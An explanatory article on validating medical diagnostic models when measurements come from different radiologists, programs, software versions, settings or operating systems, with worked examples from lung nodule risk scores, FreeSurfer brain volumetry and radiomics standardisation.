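# When clinicians or software measure the same anatomy differently: validating diagnostic models across measurement sources

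## What a diagnostic model takes in when it takes in a measurement

A diagnostic model is a formula or computer program that turns facts about a patient into a probability of disease. In models that work from medical images, many of those facts are sizes, such as the diameter of a lung nodule, the volume of a kidney, or the thickness of a layer of the retina. The measurement source is whoever or whatever supplies the size, which may be a radiologist using on-screen calipers, a program, or a radiologist correcting a program's output. Validation checks a model's probabilities against what patients turn out to have, and most of it is done with new patients and at new hospitals. A new measurement source can also change the probabilities, even when the patient and the scan are the same.

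Suppose a 50-year-old who has never smoked and never had cancer has a smooth nodule in an upper lobe, an ellipsoid 10 mm long, 8 mm wide and 6.4 mm deep. A radiologist measures the long axis and records 10 mm. A program outlines the nodule, works out its volume and reports the diameter of a sphere of that volume, which comes to 8 mm. The clinic then applies the Mayo model, which researchers derived from 629 patients seen at the Mayo Clinic between 1984 and 1986. A 2025 review, *Advances in modelling the risk of benign and malignant lung nodules*, gives the formula:

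P = e^L / (1 + e^L)

L = 0.1274 × diameter in mm + 0.7838 × upper lobe + 0.0391 × age + 1.0407 × spiculation + 1.3388 × cancer history + 0.7917 × smoking history − 6.8272

Spiculation (a spiky edge) and the other yes-or-no items count 1 for yes and 0 for no. For this patient L is −4.0884 + 0.1274 × diameter, so the program's 8 mm gives a cancer risk of 4.4% and the radiologist's 10 mm gives 5.7%. *The Value of a Seven-Autoantibody Panel Combined with the Mayo Model* summarises guidance from the American College of Chest Physicians, which prefers watchful waiting below 5% and needle biopsy from 5% to 65%. This patient's risk reaches 5% at about 9 mm, between the two readings, so the preferred option depends on which reading the model uses.

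Both the 10 mm and the program's 8 mm were measured properly, but they are different quantities with the same name. The Mayo model uses the largest diameter reported on the first chest X-ray or CT scan, so 10 mm is the matching input.

Long, Balassone and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence generated Brock score*, found the same problem on real scans. They calculated the Brock score, a nodule-risk formula designed for lung cancer screening, twice for each of 478 patients, using radiologists' readings and then a program's. The two scores fell on the same side of a 5% threshold in 73% of patients. The program counted 3.4 nodules per patient, compared with the 1.7 reported by radiologists.

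### From anatomy to prediction

Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, treat a medical image as an imperfect measurement of something nobody observes directly, the patient's true anatomy. A diameter or a volume comes one step further on:

anatomy → image → measurement → prediction

They also test the direction of the causal arrows by imagining that the image is digitally edited before anyone looks at it. If the edit makes the nodule look bigger, the caliper reading changes, so the reading is an effect of the image. The biopsy result would not change, so it is not an effect of the image.

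Getting a measurement from an image usually takes several operations. In *Developing an understanding of artificial intelligence lung nodule risk prediction*, Chetan, Dowson and colleagues (2022) automated the diameter measurement for the Brock model. Doctors first marked a point inside each nodule, and a neural network outlined the nodule from that point. Software then calculated either the longest diameter of an ellipse fitted to the outline or the sphere-equivalent diameter, ∛(6V/π) for a volume V, and entered the result into the formula. A different doctor might mark a different point, a different version of the network might draw a different outline, and the choice between the two diameters is a setting. Long and colleagues had an even earlier operation, detection, for which they had to set the confidence threshold at which the program counts a bright spot as a nodule. That threshold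 affects the nodule count, which is also an input to the Brock score.

Raters, the people who measure, outline or grade scans, may also know things that the image does not show. Castro and colleagues give the example of a rater who draws a tumour's boundary differently because they know its grade. In a causal diagram, this adds an arrow directly from disease to measurement. If the raters in a validation study know the diagnoses, their measurements can make the model look better than it will be in a clinic where nobody knows the diagnosis yet.

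### Models that take numbers, outlines or grades

The harm from changing the measurement source depends on where the measurement enters the model. The Mayo and Brock formulas are measured-input models, which take a number that has already been measured. When a new source changes that number, the predicted risk changes too, and anyone who has the coefficients can calculate the new risk by hand, as above.

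Image-feature models need an outline instead. From the voxels (the small cubes that make up a scan) inside it, software computes dozens or hundreds of radiomic features describing shape, brightness and texture, and a statistical model combines them. *CT radiomics combined with neural networks predict the malignant degree* (2025) applies this approach to ground-glass nodules, which appear as hazy patches on CT. A small difference in the outline changes many of the model's inputs. If the outline of a spherical nodule 10 mm across moves outwards by half a millimetre, the enclosed volume grows by 33%. The added shell is lung, which is mostly air and for which Chetan and colleagues used an average of −825 Hounsfield units (the CT brightness scale, on which water is 0). If the nodule averages 30, the mean brightness inside the outline drops to about −183. The effect on the predicted risk cannot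 be worked out from the size of the shift alone.

Rater-trained models learn from people's outlines or grades, which are treated as the correct answers. Castro and colleagues point out that such a model learns to reproduce the annotation process and not the underlying anatomy. Raters differ in how they annotate. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes seven expert radiologists who labelled the same 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia. All seven agreed on 52 of them, and on 11 they split four to three. A model trained on one of these radiologists' labels would apply that person's threshold for pneumonia at every hospital that installed it. If another radiologist labelled the test set, the model's score would change even though its outputs stayed the same.

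Some networks take no measurements as input. The Lung Cancer Prediction network, which Chetan and colleagues compared with the Brock model, works from the CT image and needs no diameter. Changing how the diameter is measured therefore does not affect its output, though changing the scanner might.

### Which link in the chain has changed

Distribution shift, which Castro and colleagues call dataset shift, occurs when some outside factor makes the data a model is later used on follow different patterns from the data used to build it. They classify shifts by which part of the process that produces the data has changed.

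| What changes | Name in the causal account | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The patients | Population shift | An older group of men, with larger prostates |
| How common the disease is | Prevalence shift | A cancer centre in place of a general clinic |
| How the disease shows in the anatomy | Manifestation shift | Tumours found by screening, smaller than those found through symptoms |
| The scanner or its settings | Acquisition shift | A weaker MRI magnet |
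| How people label a given image | Annotation shift | Trainees in place of senior radiologists |

When a rater-trained model is applied to new raters' labels, the change is clearly an annotation shift. Measured-input and image-feature models fit the table less well, because its annotations are the answers a model should predict, whereas a nodule's diameter is an input. Castro and colleagues remark that their treatment of measurement bias could extend to variables other than the image. This requires only a small extension, in which the patients, anatomy and image stay fixed and only the step from image to number changes. The result is an inter-rater shift if a different person measures, and an inter-tool shift if the measurement comes from different software or from another version or setting of the same software.

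*Comparative Analysis of Four Commercially Available Artificial Intelligence Software for Brain Volumetry* (Saltarelli, Di Cerbo and colleagues, 2026) compares the brain volumes that four programs measured on the same MRI scans of 47 adults. The mean volume of the hippocampus, which shrinks in Alzheimer's disease, was 7.2 mL with mdbrain, 7.5 with Neurophet AQUA, 8.2 with Pixyl and 9.3 with icobrain dm. This spread is due almost entirely to the software, since the patients, scanner and disease frequency were the same for all four programs.

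Outside such designs, the shifts tend to occur together. In *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024) trained networks on images from one manufacturer's scanners and tested them on another's, across seven datasets. AUC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, fell by an average of 0.097 for MRI, 0.067 for X-ray and 0.02 for CT. The MRI average is high mainly because of one prostate result, a fall of 0.286; the other three MRI comparisons average about 0.03. The two scanner groups also contained different patients, so some of the loss may be due to population shift. Patients and prevalence can differ greatly between sites. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (2025), 27 of 103 cases were malignant at one institution, 36 of 78 at another and 447 of 449 in a third dataset.

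Two studies of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a disease that thickens the heart muscle, show how easily a change of measurement source can be confused with a change of image. Both entered wall thickness into the European model for five-year risk of sudden death, a prognostic model that uses the same sort of arithmetic as a diagnostic one. In *Maximal wall thickness measurement in hypertrophic cardiomyopathy* (Captur, Manisty and colleagues, 2021), 70 experienced readers measured shared images. Their ultrasound readings had a standard deviation of 20% around each image's mean. Raising and then lowering the wall thickness of 769 other patients by that amount moved 19.5% of them into another risk group. Although this stress test of the model does not count patients whom two readers actually classified differently, it varies only the reading. In *Sudden cardiac death risk in hypertrophic cardiomyopathy*,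 13.7% of 673 patients changed risk group when the thickness came from MRI instead of ultrasound. Both the image and the measurement changed, so the percentage cannot be divided between them.

Labels raise the same difficulty. In *A Diagnostic Framework for Annotation Shift in Cross-Domain Machine Learning*, a thesis on X-ray grading of hip osteoarthritis, Ianatchkova (2026) defines annotation shift as a change in the label given the patient's true state. Castro and colleagues define it as a change in the label given the image. Ianatchkova objects to this because a radiologist who receives images from an unfamiliar scanner may seem to grade differently only because the same disease looks different on them. Ianatchkova's definition is hard to apply directly, since the true state is rarely available. Having both sources measure the same scans avoids much of the problem, because the image then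 cannot differ between them.

### Offset, scale and random error

When two sources measure the same thing, a simple equation describes most of the difference between them:

W = offset + scale × X + random error

X is the value from the source that the model's developers used, and W is the value from the new source. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, took this equation from the statistics of measurement error and gave everyday examples of its parts. There is an offset when a clinic replaces its blood glucose monitor with one from another maker that is calibrated differently, and every reading shifts by the same amount. The scale is below 1 when people report their own weight, because they tend to understate it, heavier people by more. Random error occurs when someone steps on the same bathroom scales several times and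 gets slightly different readings, some higher and some lower.

Offset and scale are hard to tell apart when only averages are available. Suppose a new program reports 9.0 mL for a hippocampus previously measured at 7.5 mL. Either an offset of 1.5 mL or a scale of 1.2 would explain the change. For a patient with a shrunken hippocampus of 5.0 mL, however, the offset would give 6.5 mL and the scale 6.0 mL. Distinguishing them requires paired values across the whole range of sizes, which the four means from Saltarelli and colleagues do not provide.

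All three parts may also differ between people with and without the disease. Luijken and colleagues call this differential error, and it can arise when the rater already knows the diagnosis.

### Ranking, calibration and the decision

Replacing X with W can worsen three properties of a model, though not necessarily all of them. In the invented example below, the odds of cancer are even at 14 mm and double with every additional 2 mm. The developers used source A, and source B reads 2 mm higher for every patient, a pure offset.

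| Patient | Cancer | Diameter, source A | Risk, source A | Diameter, source B | Risk, source B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 6 mm | 6% | 8 mm | 11% |
| 2 | No | 8 mm | 11% | 10 mm | 20% |
| 3 | No | 10 mm | 20% | 12 mm | 33% |
| 4 | Yes | 12 mm | 33% | 14 mm | 50% |
| 5 | No | 14 mm | 50% | 16 mm | 67% |
| 6 | Yes | 18 mm | 80% | 20 mm | 89% |

The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random diseased patient above a random healthy one. Two patients with cancer and four without make eight pairs, and the model gives the patient with cancer the higher risk in every pair except patients 4 and 5. The AUC is therefore 7/8, or 0.875. It is the same for both sources because adding 2 mm to every patient's measurement doesn't change their order.

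Calibration is how well predicted risks match observed frequencies. Source A's risks add up to 2.0 expected cancers, and there were two. Source B's add up to 2.7. Statisticians also report a calibration slope, which is 1 when the spread of predictions is right, below 1 when predictions are too extreme and above 1 when they huddle too close to the average. The offset does not touch the slope either, since it doubles everyone's odds alike. A validator who looked only at the AUC and the slope would miss the fault. (Six patients are enough to show the arithmetic and far too few for a real check: Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller outcome group.)

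A decision threshold is the risk at which care changes. If patients have a biopsy at a risk of 10% or more, five of the six would have one based on source A's measurements, and all six would based on source B's. Patient 1, who has no cancer, would have a biopsy only because the two sources' measurements differ by 2 mm.

All of this holds even if source A measures the nodules inaccurately. If it read 2 mm low on every one, the model would still need its readings, because the developers fitted the coefficients to them. X therefore stands for the measurement the developers used, which may be the less accurate of the two. A drawback of this convention is that if X is noisy, a line fitted to paired readings comes out too flat and makes the scale look smaller than it is. (Luijken and colleagues instead use X for the more precise measurement.)

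Saltarelli and colleagues had no anatomical reference standard, and they warn against assuming that a higher volume is more accurate. Switching a dementia model from mdbrain to icobrain dm volumes would lower its predicted risks whichever program was closer to the truth, because icobrain dm's hippocampal volumes average 2.1 mL larger and the model assigns lower risk to larger hippocampi. Even more precise measurements can worsen calibration. In simulations by Luijken and colleagues, more precise inputs at validation generally raised the AUC but pushed the calibration slope well above 1, so high-risk patients received risk estimates that were too low.

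## Listing the software, versions and settings that change a measurement

Saltarelli and colleagues compared four programs, whose volumes for the same hippocampi differed by up to 2.1 mL. A validator therefore cannot tell from the words "hippocampal volume" on a report whether two sources will agree. Programs differ in what they count as part of a structure, how they find its edge and their default settings. The same program can also give different values after an update or on a different operating system. A validator who lists these details for both sources knows what to test, and can sometimes remove a difference before testing.

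### Definitions and algorithms

FreeSurfer is a free program that outlines brain regions on MRI. Its total for grey matter includes the cortex, the deep grey matter and the cerebellum, but leaves out the brainstem. To make FreeSurfer's white matter volume more comparable with other programs' volumes, *Agreement and longitudinal repeatability of established brain volumetry pipelines across healthy controls* used a custom total, which added the whole brainstem to the white matter of the cerebrum and cerebellum. If a model built for one program's white matter volume is given another's, the value may wrongly include or leave out the brainstem.

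Definitions can also change between versions of one program. FreeSurfer 5.3 divides the hippocampus into eight subregions, while version 6.0 divides it into twelve, using a new atlas (a map of typical anatomy) based partly on very detailed postmortem brain scans. *Heritability and reliability of automatically segmented human hippocampal formation subregions* (Whelan, Hibar and colleagues, 2015) compared the eight subregions that both versions name. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of a measurement's variance that comes from real differences between patients, ranged from 0.34 to 0.84. The form of ICC used in the paper ignores constant offsets, so agreement on the actual volumes may be worse. The units also changed. Version 5.3 counted voxels half a millimetre wide, so a subregion of 400 mm³ came out as 3,200, and Whelan and colleagues had to divide every older value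 by 8.

Programs that share a definition may still draw boundaries in different places. Archibald, Igwe and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact and Reliability of Tissue Segmentation on In Vivo Magnetic Resonance*, ran brain scans of 13 healthy adults through three programs that sort voxels into grey matter, white matter and fluid. ANTs and SPM start from maps of where each tissue usually lies, whereas FSL relies on a voxel's brightness and the tissue type of its neighbours. In the same cube of parietal lobe, the average share of grey matter was 45% with ANTs, 43% with FSL and 56% with SPM. When these shares were used to calculate the concentration of creatine, a chemical involved in energy use, the result was 10% higher with FSL than with SPM. Each program gave almost the same averages when the volunteers had a second scan, so a clinic that tested only the repeatability of its own program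 would not have detected these differences.

### Default settings and updates in radiomics

Texture features, which describe the pattern of light and dark voxels inside an outline, depend on settings that the user can change. In *Reliability and prognostic value of radiomic features are highly dependent on choice*, Fornacon-Wood, Mistry and colleagues (2020) calculated 17 features with four programs, using the same tumour outlines in each. The CT scans came from 108 patients with head and neck cancer, 37 with small-cell lung cancer and 47 with non-small-cell lung cancer. PyRadiomics, LIFEx and CERR follow the Image Biomarker Standardisation Initiative (IBSI), an international project that defines radiomic features, but IBEX does not.

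With matched settings, 4 of the 17 features had an ICC above 0.9 across all four programs in every dataset: volume, mean brightness, maximum brightness and skewness (how lopsided the spread of brightness is). When Fornacon-Wood and colleagues left IBEX out, 15 of the 17 reached that level. IBEX was the only program that didn't follow the standard, so differences specific to it may explain much of that gain.

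With the three IBSI programs returned to their default settings, only 6 features stayed above 0.9, and all nine texture features fell below 0.5. Six of those nine come from the grey-level co-occurrence matrix, a table of how often a voxel of one brightness lies next to a voxel of another. Before filling in the table, a program sorts the brightness values into bins, and the programs' default settings for this step differ widely.

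| Program | Bins | Brightness range | Directions in which it looks for neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIFEx | 400 | −1000 to 3000 | 13 |
| IBEX | 100 | 0 to 2100 | 13 |
| PyRadiomics | As many as needed, each 25 units wide | The tumour's own minimum to maximum | 13 |
| CERR | 20, each 25 units wide | 0 to 500 | 4 |
| Matched settings in the study | 64 | The tumour's own minimum to maximum | 13 |

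LIFEx uses bins 10 Hounsfield units wide. Two neighbouring voxels at 30 and 45 units fall into different bins in LIFEx but the same bin in CERR, so the pair adds to the tumour's measured contrast only in LIFEx.

Software updates also changed some measurements. Fornacon-Wood and colleagues compared an older and a newer version of each IBSI program. PyRadiomics gave nearly the same values in both. CERR's texture features changed because the older version had a binning error, which its developers fixed after the researchers reported a discrepancy. The two CERR versions were a week apart, and only a code for each state of the source files distinguished them. In LIFEx, the update changed sphericity (how close a shape is to a sphere) and minimum brightness, and several other features changed with the minimum.

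The settings also affected which features seemed to predict survival. Of the 108 patients with head and neck cancer, 28 died during follow-up. With matched settings, eight features had a statistically significant link to survival in all four programs, and five more had one in the three IBSI programs but not in IBEX. With default settings, most of the texture features no longer had a statistically significant link to survival.

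The link between death rate and joint entropy, which measures how varied the pairs of neighbouring voxels are, changed direction with the settings. The hazard ratio, which here compares death rates between patients one standard deviation apart in joint entropy, was 0.56 to 0.59 with matched settings and 1.5 with default settings. Patients with higher entropy therefore died at a lower rate in the first analysis and at a higher rate in the second. The paper describes both results as significant, but it also says a different feature was the only texture feature that stayed significant with default settings. With 28 deaths and so many tests, neither ratio is precise.

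Binning alone can produce such a reversal. The invented example below uses the simpler entropy of single voxels, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of voxels in each bin.

| | Tumour A | Tumour B |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness of the voxels | Evenly spread from 0 to 100 | 95% evenly spread from 0 to 100, and 5% at −700 because the outline includes some air |
| Entropy with 64 bins from minimum to maximum | 6.0 | 3.1 |
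| Entropy with bins 25 units wide | 2.0 | 2.2 |

With 64 bins, the air stretches tumour B's range to 800 units, so each bin is 12.5 units wide and the tissue fills only eight of them. With fixed-width bins, the tissue fills four bins in both tumours, and the air slightly raises B's entropy. Tumour A therefore has the higher entropy with 64 bins, but the lower entropy with fixed-width bins. A model fitted with one setting and used with the other would rank these two patients in the wrong order.

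### What the standardisation initiative checks

The IBSI began in 2015, when many groups were writing their own radiomics software. According to one of its manuals, *Standardised convolutional filtering for radiomics* (2020), the initiative provides shared names and definitions, a standard sequence of processing steps, tools for checking software and guidelines for reporting. Definitions have permanent four-character codes, so a paper can identify a feature exactly even if programs name it differently. *Radiomics in preclinical imaging research* reports that the IBSI has standardised 169 features.

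Developers check a program by running it on a digital phantom, a small artificial image, and comparing the results with the IBSI's reference values. *Benchmarking features from different radiomics toolkits / toolboxes using Image Biomarkers Standardization Initiative* (2020) describes the phantom as a block of 5 × 4 × 4 voxels whose brightness levels are already whole numbers, so the program does not have to bin them. Two programs can therefore both match the reference values and still have incompatible default bins, as LIFEx and CERR do. *Image biomarker standardisation initiative*, the reference manual by Zwanenburg, Leger and colleagues (2016), also has a second phantom, made from a CT scan of a real lung cancer. That phantom is closer to clinical use, but a program's success on it with prescribed settings does not show which settings a hospital will choose.

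In *Evaluating feature extraction reproducibility across image biomarker standardization initiative‐compliant radiomics platforms*, Shin, Sheen and colleagues (2025) ran the small phantom through LIFEx, PyRadiomics and CERR. Their list had 215 features instead of 169, partly because it counted two ways of calculating some texture features separately. The three programs had only 64 of these features in common. Across those 64, the correlation between any two programs was above 0.999. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it appears, because with a single phantom the correlation is calculated across features instead of patients, and features with very large values can dominate it.

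Six of CERR's 13 shape features differed from the reference value by more than 5%. Shin and colleagues attribute this to CERR's different method of calculating three-dimensional shapes. The phantom probably exaggerates these differences, because 68 of its 80 voxels lie on the surface. On real tumours, Fornacon-Wood and colleagues found ICCs of at least 0.996 between the sphericity values from CERR and PyRadiomics.

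Kurtosis, which describes how heavy the tails of the brightness distribution are, differed because its formula varies. The IBSI, LIFEx and CERR subtract 3, so that a normal distribution scores 0. PyRadiomics does not, so its values are always 3 higher. This is easy to correct once someone notices it. Otherwise, if a logistic model fitted to values with 3 subtracted is given PyRadiomics values, a kurtosis coefficient of 0.2 multiplies every patient's predicted odds of disease by e^0.6, or about 1.8.

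Comparisons between programs commonly standardise the values first, which hides any offset or difference in scale. Fusco, Festa and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the multi-software robustness of radiomic biomarkers*, compared 42 features from three products on 97 tumours of the liver and bowel after converting each product's values to z-scores (subtracting that product's mean and dividing by its standard deviation). Their list of highly reproducible features is useful for choosing features that rank patients similarly across products, but a model with fixed coefficients may still give wrong risks if it receives the raw values.

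The IBSI also allows more than one way to combine directions in a co-occurrence matrix. Shin and colleagues report that LIFEx uses the merged method and PyRadiomics the averaged one. Take an image of four voxels:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 2 |
| Bottom | 1 | 2 |

Every left–right pair joins a 1 and a 2. Every up–down pair joins two equal values. Counting each pair both ways round gives these shares:

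| Pair | Left–right | Up–down | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 then 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 then 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 then 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 then 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Joint entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits |

The averaged method calculates the entropy in each direction and takes the mean, giving 1 bit. The merged method pools the pairs into one matrix first, giving 2 bits. Both results are correct. Contrast, the average squared difference between neighbours, is 0.5 by either method, so a validator who checked only contrast would not see that the programs worked differently.

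In a real tumour, with 13 directions and thousands of pairs, the matrices for different directions are more alike and the two methods give closer results. At least eight of the nine texture features in the study by Fornacon-Wood and colleagues had ICCs above 0.9 across the three IBSI programs once the settings matched. *Radiomics and the Image Biomarker Standardisation Initiative (IBSI)*, a review, concludes that the standard helps most with shape and simple brightness features and leaves more variation in complex textures. The IBSI label is a reason to expect that two programs can agree if their settings match.

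### FreeSurfer versions, computers and operating systems

FreeSurfer takes each brain scan through more than 30 processing stages, and a change in an early stage affects the later ones. *The Effects of FreeSurfer Version, Workstation Type, and Macintosh Operating System Version* (Gronenschild, Habets and colleagues, 2012) reports results for 30 scans processed with versions 4.3.1, 4.5.0 and 5.0.0, on Mac and Hewlett-Packard workstations and under two Mac operating systems. Repeating a run on the same machine with the same software changed nothing. Moving from either older version to 5.0.0 changed the volume of a brain region by 8.8% on average (from 1.3% to 64%, depending on the region) and the thickness of the cortex by 2.8%. Switching the workstation or the operating system had about half as much effect.

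Those averages ignore whether a value went up or down. For version 4.3.1, Gronenschild and colleagues found an average volume difference of 4.3% between the two types of workstation when they ignored the sign and 0.1% when they kept it. Changing the workstation therefore added mostly random error. Changing the version also shifted measurements of whole regions in one direction, by amounts ranging from a 35% fall to a 34% rise.

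Some of these differences are about as large as the effects of disease. Gronenschild and colleagues cite a study in which Alzheimer's disease changed the volume of the left parahippocampal gyrus, a fold of cortex beside the hippocampus, by 14%. The change in FreeSurfer version altered the measured volume of the same gyrus by 13%.

The operating system can affect the measured size of a brain region. Glatard, Lewis and colleagues (2015), in *Reproducibility of neuroimaging analyses across operating systems*, found the cause by recording the calculations that FSL passed to the system's mathematics library. They processed 150 brain scans under two Linux systems, one with a library from 2006 and the other with one from 2013. Given the same input, functions such as the cosine sometimes returned answers that differed in the last binary digit. FSL later rounds some numbers down to decide how many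 times to repeat a step. If one system gives 3.0000000 and the other 2.9999999, FSL repeats the step three times on the first and twice on the second.

These differences built up as the processing got longer. Stripping the skull gave identical results on both systems, but outlining the deep structures of the brain did so in only 286 of 2,250 cases. Most of the other outlines were still very close, with a Dice coefficient (the overlap between two outlines, where 1 is perfect) of about 0.99. In small structures such as the amygdala, however, it fell as low as 0.59.

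Developers can reduce the problem by building the mathematical functions into the program, but measurements can then differ between builds of the same version. Glatard and colleagues compared two builds of FreeSurfer 5.3.0, made for different versions of Linux, and found different cortical thicknesses in part of the left frontal lobe.

Later releases have not removed the differences between versions. Haddad, Pizzagalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multisite test–retest reliability and compatibility of brain metrics derived from FreeSurfer versions*, compared versions 5.3, 6.0 and 7.1 on scans of 76 healthy adults. Agreement depended heavily on the region:

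| Measurement | ICC, 7.1 and 6.0 | ICC, 7.1 and 5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Total surface area of the cortex | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Average thickness of the cortex | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Thickness of the isthmus of the cingulate gyrus | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| Volume of the pallidum | Above 0.87 | 0.34 |

The cingulate gyrus is a fold on the inner surface of each hemisphere, and the pallidum is a small structure deep in the brain. When the same people were scanned again, each version gave similar measurements of both structures across the two scans. The pallidum results come mainly from errors in version 5.3. In a separate group of 106 people, its outline of the left pallidum failed visual inspection in 18.9%, compared with 0.9% for each newer version. A model fitted to version 5.3's volumes would still need volumes from that version, despite these errors.

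The version also affected research findings. In the same 106 people, Haddad and colleagues found a significant link between age and cortical thickness in 43 regions with version 5.3, 32 with version 6.0 and 29 with version 7.1. A high correlation between versions does not rule out such problems. Rizzo, Shimony and colleagues (2026), in *Variability in Volumetric Measures Between Different Versions of FreeSurfer*, found strong linear relationships between versions 5.3 and 7.4 in 18 people, but also offsets that varied by region.

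*Brain-age in ultra-low-field MRI* reports how well a model estimated people's ages from brain measurements taken on scanners with very weak magnets. With FreeSurfer 7.4.0 and its standard command, R², the share of the variation in age that the estimates explained, was −0.01, slightly worse than guessing the average age for everyone. The same command in version 8.0.0 gave 0.29. A different command, intended for clinical scans, gave 0.56 in version 7.4.0 and 0.54 in version 8.0.0. The command mattered more than the version, so a record that lists only the version would omit the main cause of these differences.

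### A model tied to one version

Li, Rockall and colleagues (2026) state in *A computational model to describe multi-regional brain architecture during neurodegeneration* that their own model has this dependence. The model separates people with Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment from healthy people and from those with Parkinson's disease or frontotemporal dementia. FreeSurfer 7.3.2 outlines the brain regions, a second program calculates radiomic features inside them, and the model combines 363 features from 100 regions. Its AUC was 0.84 in 318 people held out of the training data.

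Li and colleagues warn that the model works only with the same feature-extraction software and operating system. When they tried FreeSurfer 8.1.0, it produced no outline of the choroid plexus, the tissue that makes cerebrospinal fluid, in 10 patients. A model that needs a feature from a missing region cannot calculate a risk. Other outlines differed slightly, which may be more dangerous because the model still returns a probability. They report these changes in the outlines but not how far the AUC would fall with another version. They mention FastSurfer, a neural network that outlines the brain in under an hour, to save time, but using it would be another inter-tool shift and would need its own test.

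They also split the processing across three computers with the same operating system, after checking that the machines gave the same result for one randomly chosen person. One scan is a weak check because a difference between machines may affect only a few people. When Glatard and colleagues moved one build of FreeSurfer to another operating system, the results changed for only 6 of 146 people. At that rate, a check would need 72 scans to have a 95% chance of including at least one affected person.

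### The measurement record

Li and colleagues published the exact FreeSurfer build, operating system, processors and brightness settings they used, so another team can try to reproduce their measurements. A validator needs these details for both the developers' measurement source and the new one. The example below is for a model that uses hippocampal volume as an input. It is invented, except for the developers' FreeSurfer build and operating system, which come from Li and colleagues.

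| Item | Developers' source | New clinic's source |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Left plus right hippocampus (FreeSurfer labels 17 and 53), in mm³, with no correction for head size | The same labels, in mL, with no correction for head size |
| Image series | T1-weighted MRI, 3 tesla, 1 mm voxels, original files | The same type of scan, original files |
| Tool | FreeSurfer | FreeSurfer |
| Version and build | 7.3.2, build for Ubuntu 18, dated 4 August 2022 | 8.1.0, build for Ubuntu 22 |
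| Settings | Standard command (recon-all) with the option for 3-tesla scans | Standard command without that option |
| Operating system | Ubuntu 18.04 | Ubuntu 22.04 |
| Manual edits | None; the team excluded scans with visible errors | A technician corrects visible errors and saves the outline before and after |

The description of the image series should include anything done to the files before measurement. Archibald and colleagues found that removing faces from scans, as researchers do to protect privacy when sharing data, slightly changed the results from FSL and SPM but not those from ANTs.

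Manual edits need their own line in the list because a program's output corrected by a technician is a different measurement source from the program's output alone. Haddad and colleagues excluded scans with faulty outlines from part of their analysis because nobody could have corrected the output of three versions in exactly the same way. However, a model tested only on scans that the software handles well may do worse in a clinic that has to measure every patient.

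For a radiomic feature, the definition should include the IBSI code. The settings should cover any change to the voxel size, the bins and their range, the distance between neighbours, the method of combining directions and any filters. The tool entry should also name the software that a commercial product uses to calculate the feature. Two of the three products that Fusco and colleagues compared, Siemens syngo.via and 3D Slicer, use PyRadiomics, so their close agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between independent programs would be.

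In the hippocampus example, the clinic can multiply its volumes by 1,000, switch on the 3-tesla option and give the model the volumes measured before the technician's corrections. It would also have to exclude scans with visible errors, as the developers did, or test separately how the model performs on them. To match the version, build and operating system, the clinic could install FreeSurfer 7.3.2 in a container, a package that holds a program together with the system files it needs. To keep version 8.1.0 instead, it would have to measure the same scans with both versions to see how far the volumes differ. Any later update changes the record again, so someone has to decide whether to repeat the comparison before the new version goes into use.

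## Finding where clinicians differ, and where models have copied one of them

A measurement record can list a program's version and every setting, but it can say little about a clinician beyond a name, years of experience and the written protocol. Two radiologists who follow the same protocol still have choices to make, and some of these choices make one radiologist's values consistently higher than the other's. A validator can find such habits only by comparing the radiologists' measurements of the same scans.

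### Choices that a protocol leaves open

Radiologists often disagree about where to measure. Zacharias and Svahn (2024), in *Interobserver Variability in Manual Versus Semi-Automatic CT Assessments*, had three radiologists measure 26 solid lung nodules, about 3 to 10 mm across. Each radiologist averaged a nodule's longest diameter on one slice and the diameter at right angles to it. The nodules were marked, but the radiologists chose the slice and whether to view the nodule from above, the front or the side. All three chose the same viewing plane for only 12 of 25 nodules. Rounded to the nearest millimetre, their averages differed for 17 nodules, five of them by 2 mm.

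An ellipsoid nodule like the one for which the Mayo model gave two different risks might be 10 mm long, 8 mm wide and 6.4 mm deep. Its average diameter is 9.0 mm in the plane of its length and width, but 8.2 mm in the plane of its length and depth. Both planes contain the longest diameter, so two radiologists could choose different planes and both follow the protocol.

Small differences in caliper placement matter more when a formula multiplies diameters. Doctors track glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, by measuring the area of the tumour that takes up contrast dye. They multiply its longest diameter by the longest diameter at right angles to it. A reader who places the calipers slightly too far out and measures both diameters 10% too long gets a product 21% too large.

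Raters also differ in how they treat blurred edges. A voxel at the edge of an organ may contain both the organ and its surroundings, so its brightness falls in between, and the rater must decide whether to include it. Spicer, Lloyd-Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating MRI Colon Volume Measurements and Reducing InterObserver Variation through Automatic Segmentation*, compared two observers who outlined the colon on MRI. One recorded consistently larger volumes, probably because that observer included these mixed voxels and the other did not.

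If one rater always draws the edge of a nodule half a millimetre further out than a colleague, their diameters differ by a constant 1 mm. The difference in volume depends on the nodule's size. It is 73% for a spherical nodule 5 mm across but only 16% for one 20 mm across, so no single constant or multiplier describes it.

Raters pick up many habits from whoever trained them. In *Impact of individual rater style on deep learning uncertainty*, Vincent, Gros and Cohen-Adad (2021) studied brain scans of 15 people with multiple sclerosis (MS), a disease that leaves small damaged patches, or lesions, in the brain. Seven junior raters from three centres, all trained by senior raters at their own centres, had outlined the lesions on every scan. When they plotted each rater's habit against the rater's scatter, the raters fell into three clusters, one for each centre. The clusters were at most 12,000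 voxels in radius and lay 21,000 to 47,000 voxels apart. Two raters from one department may therefore agree closely with each other while both differ from the people who measured for the model's developers.

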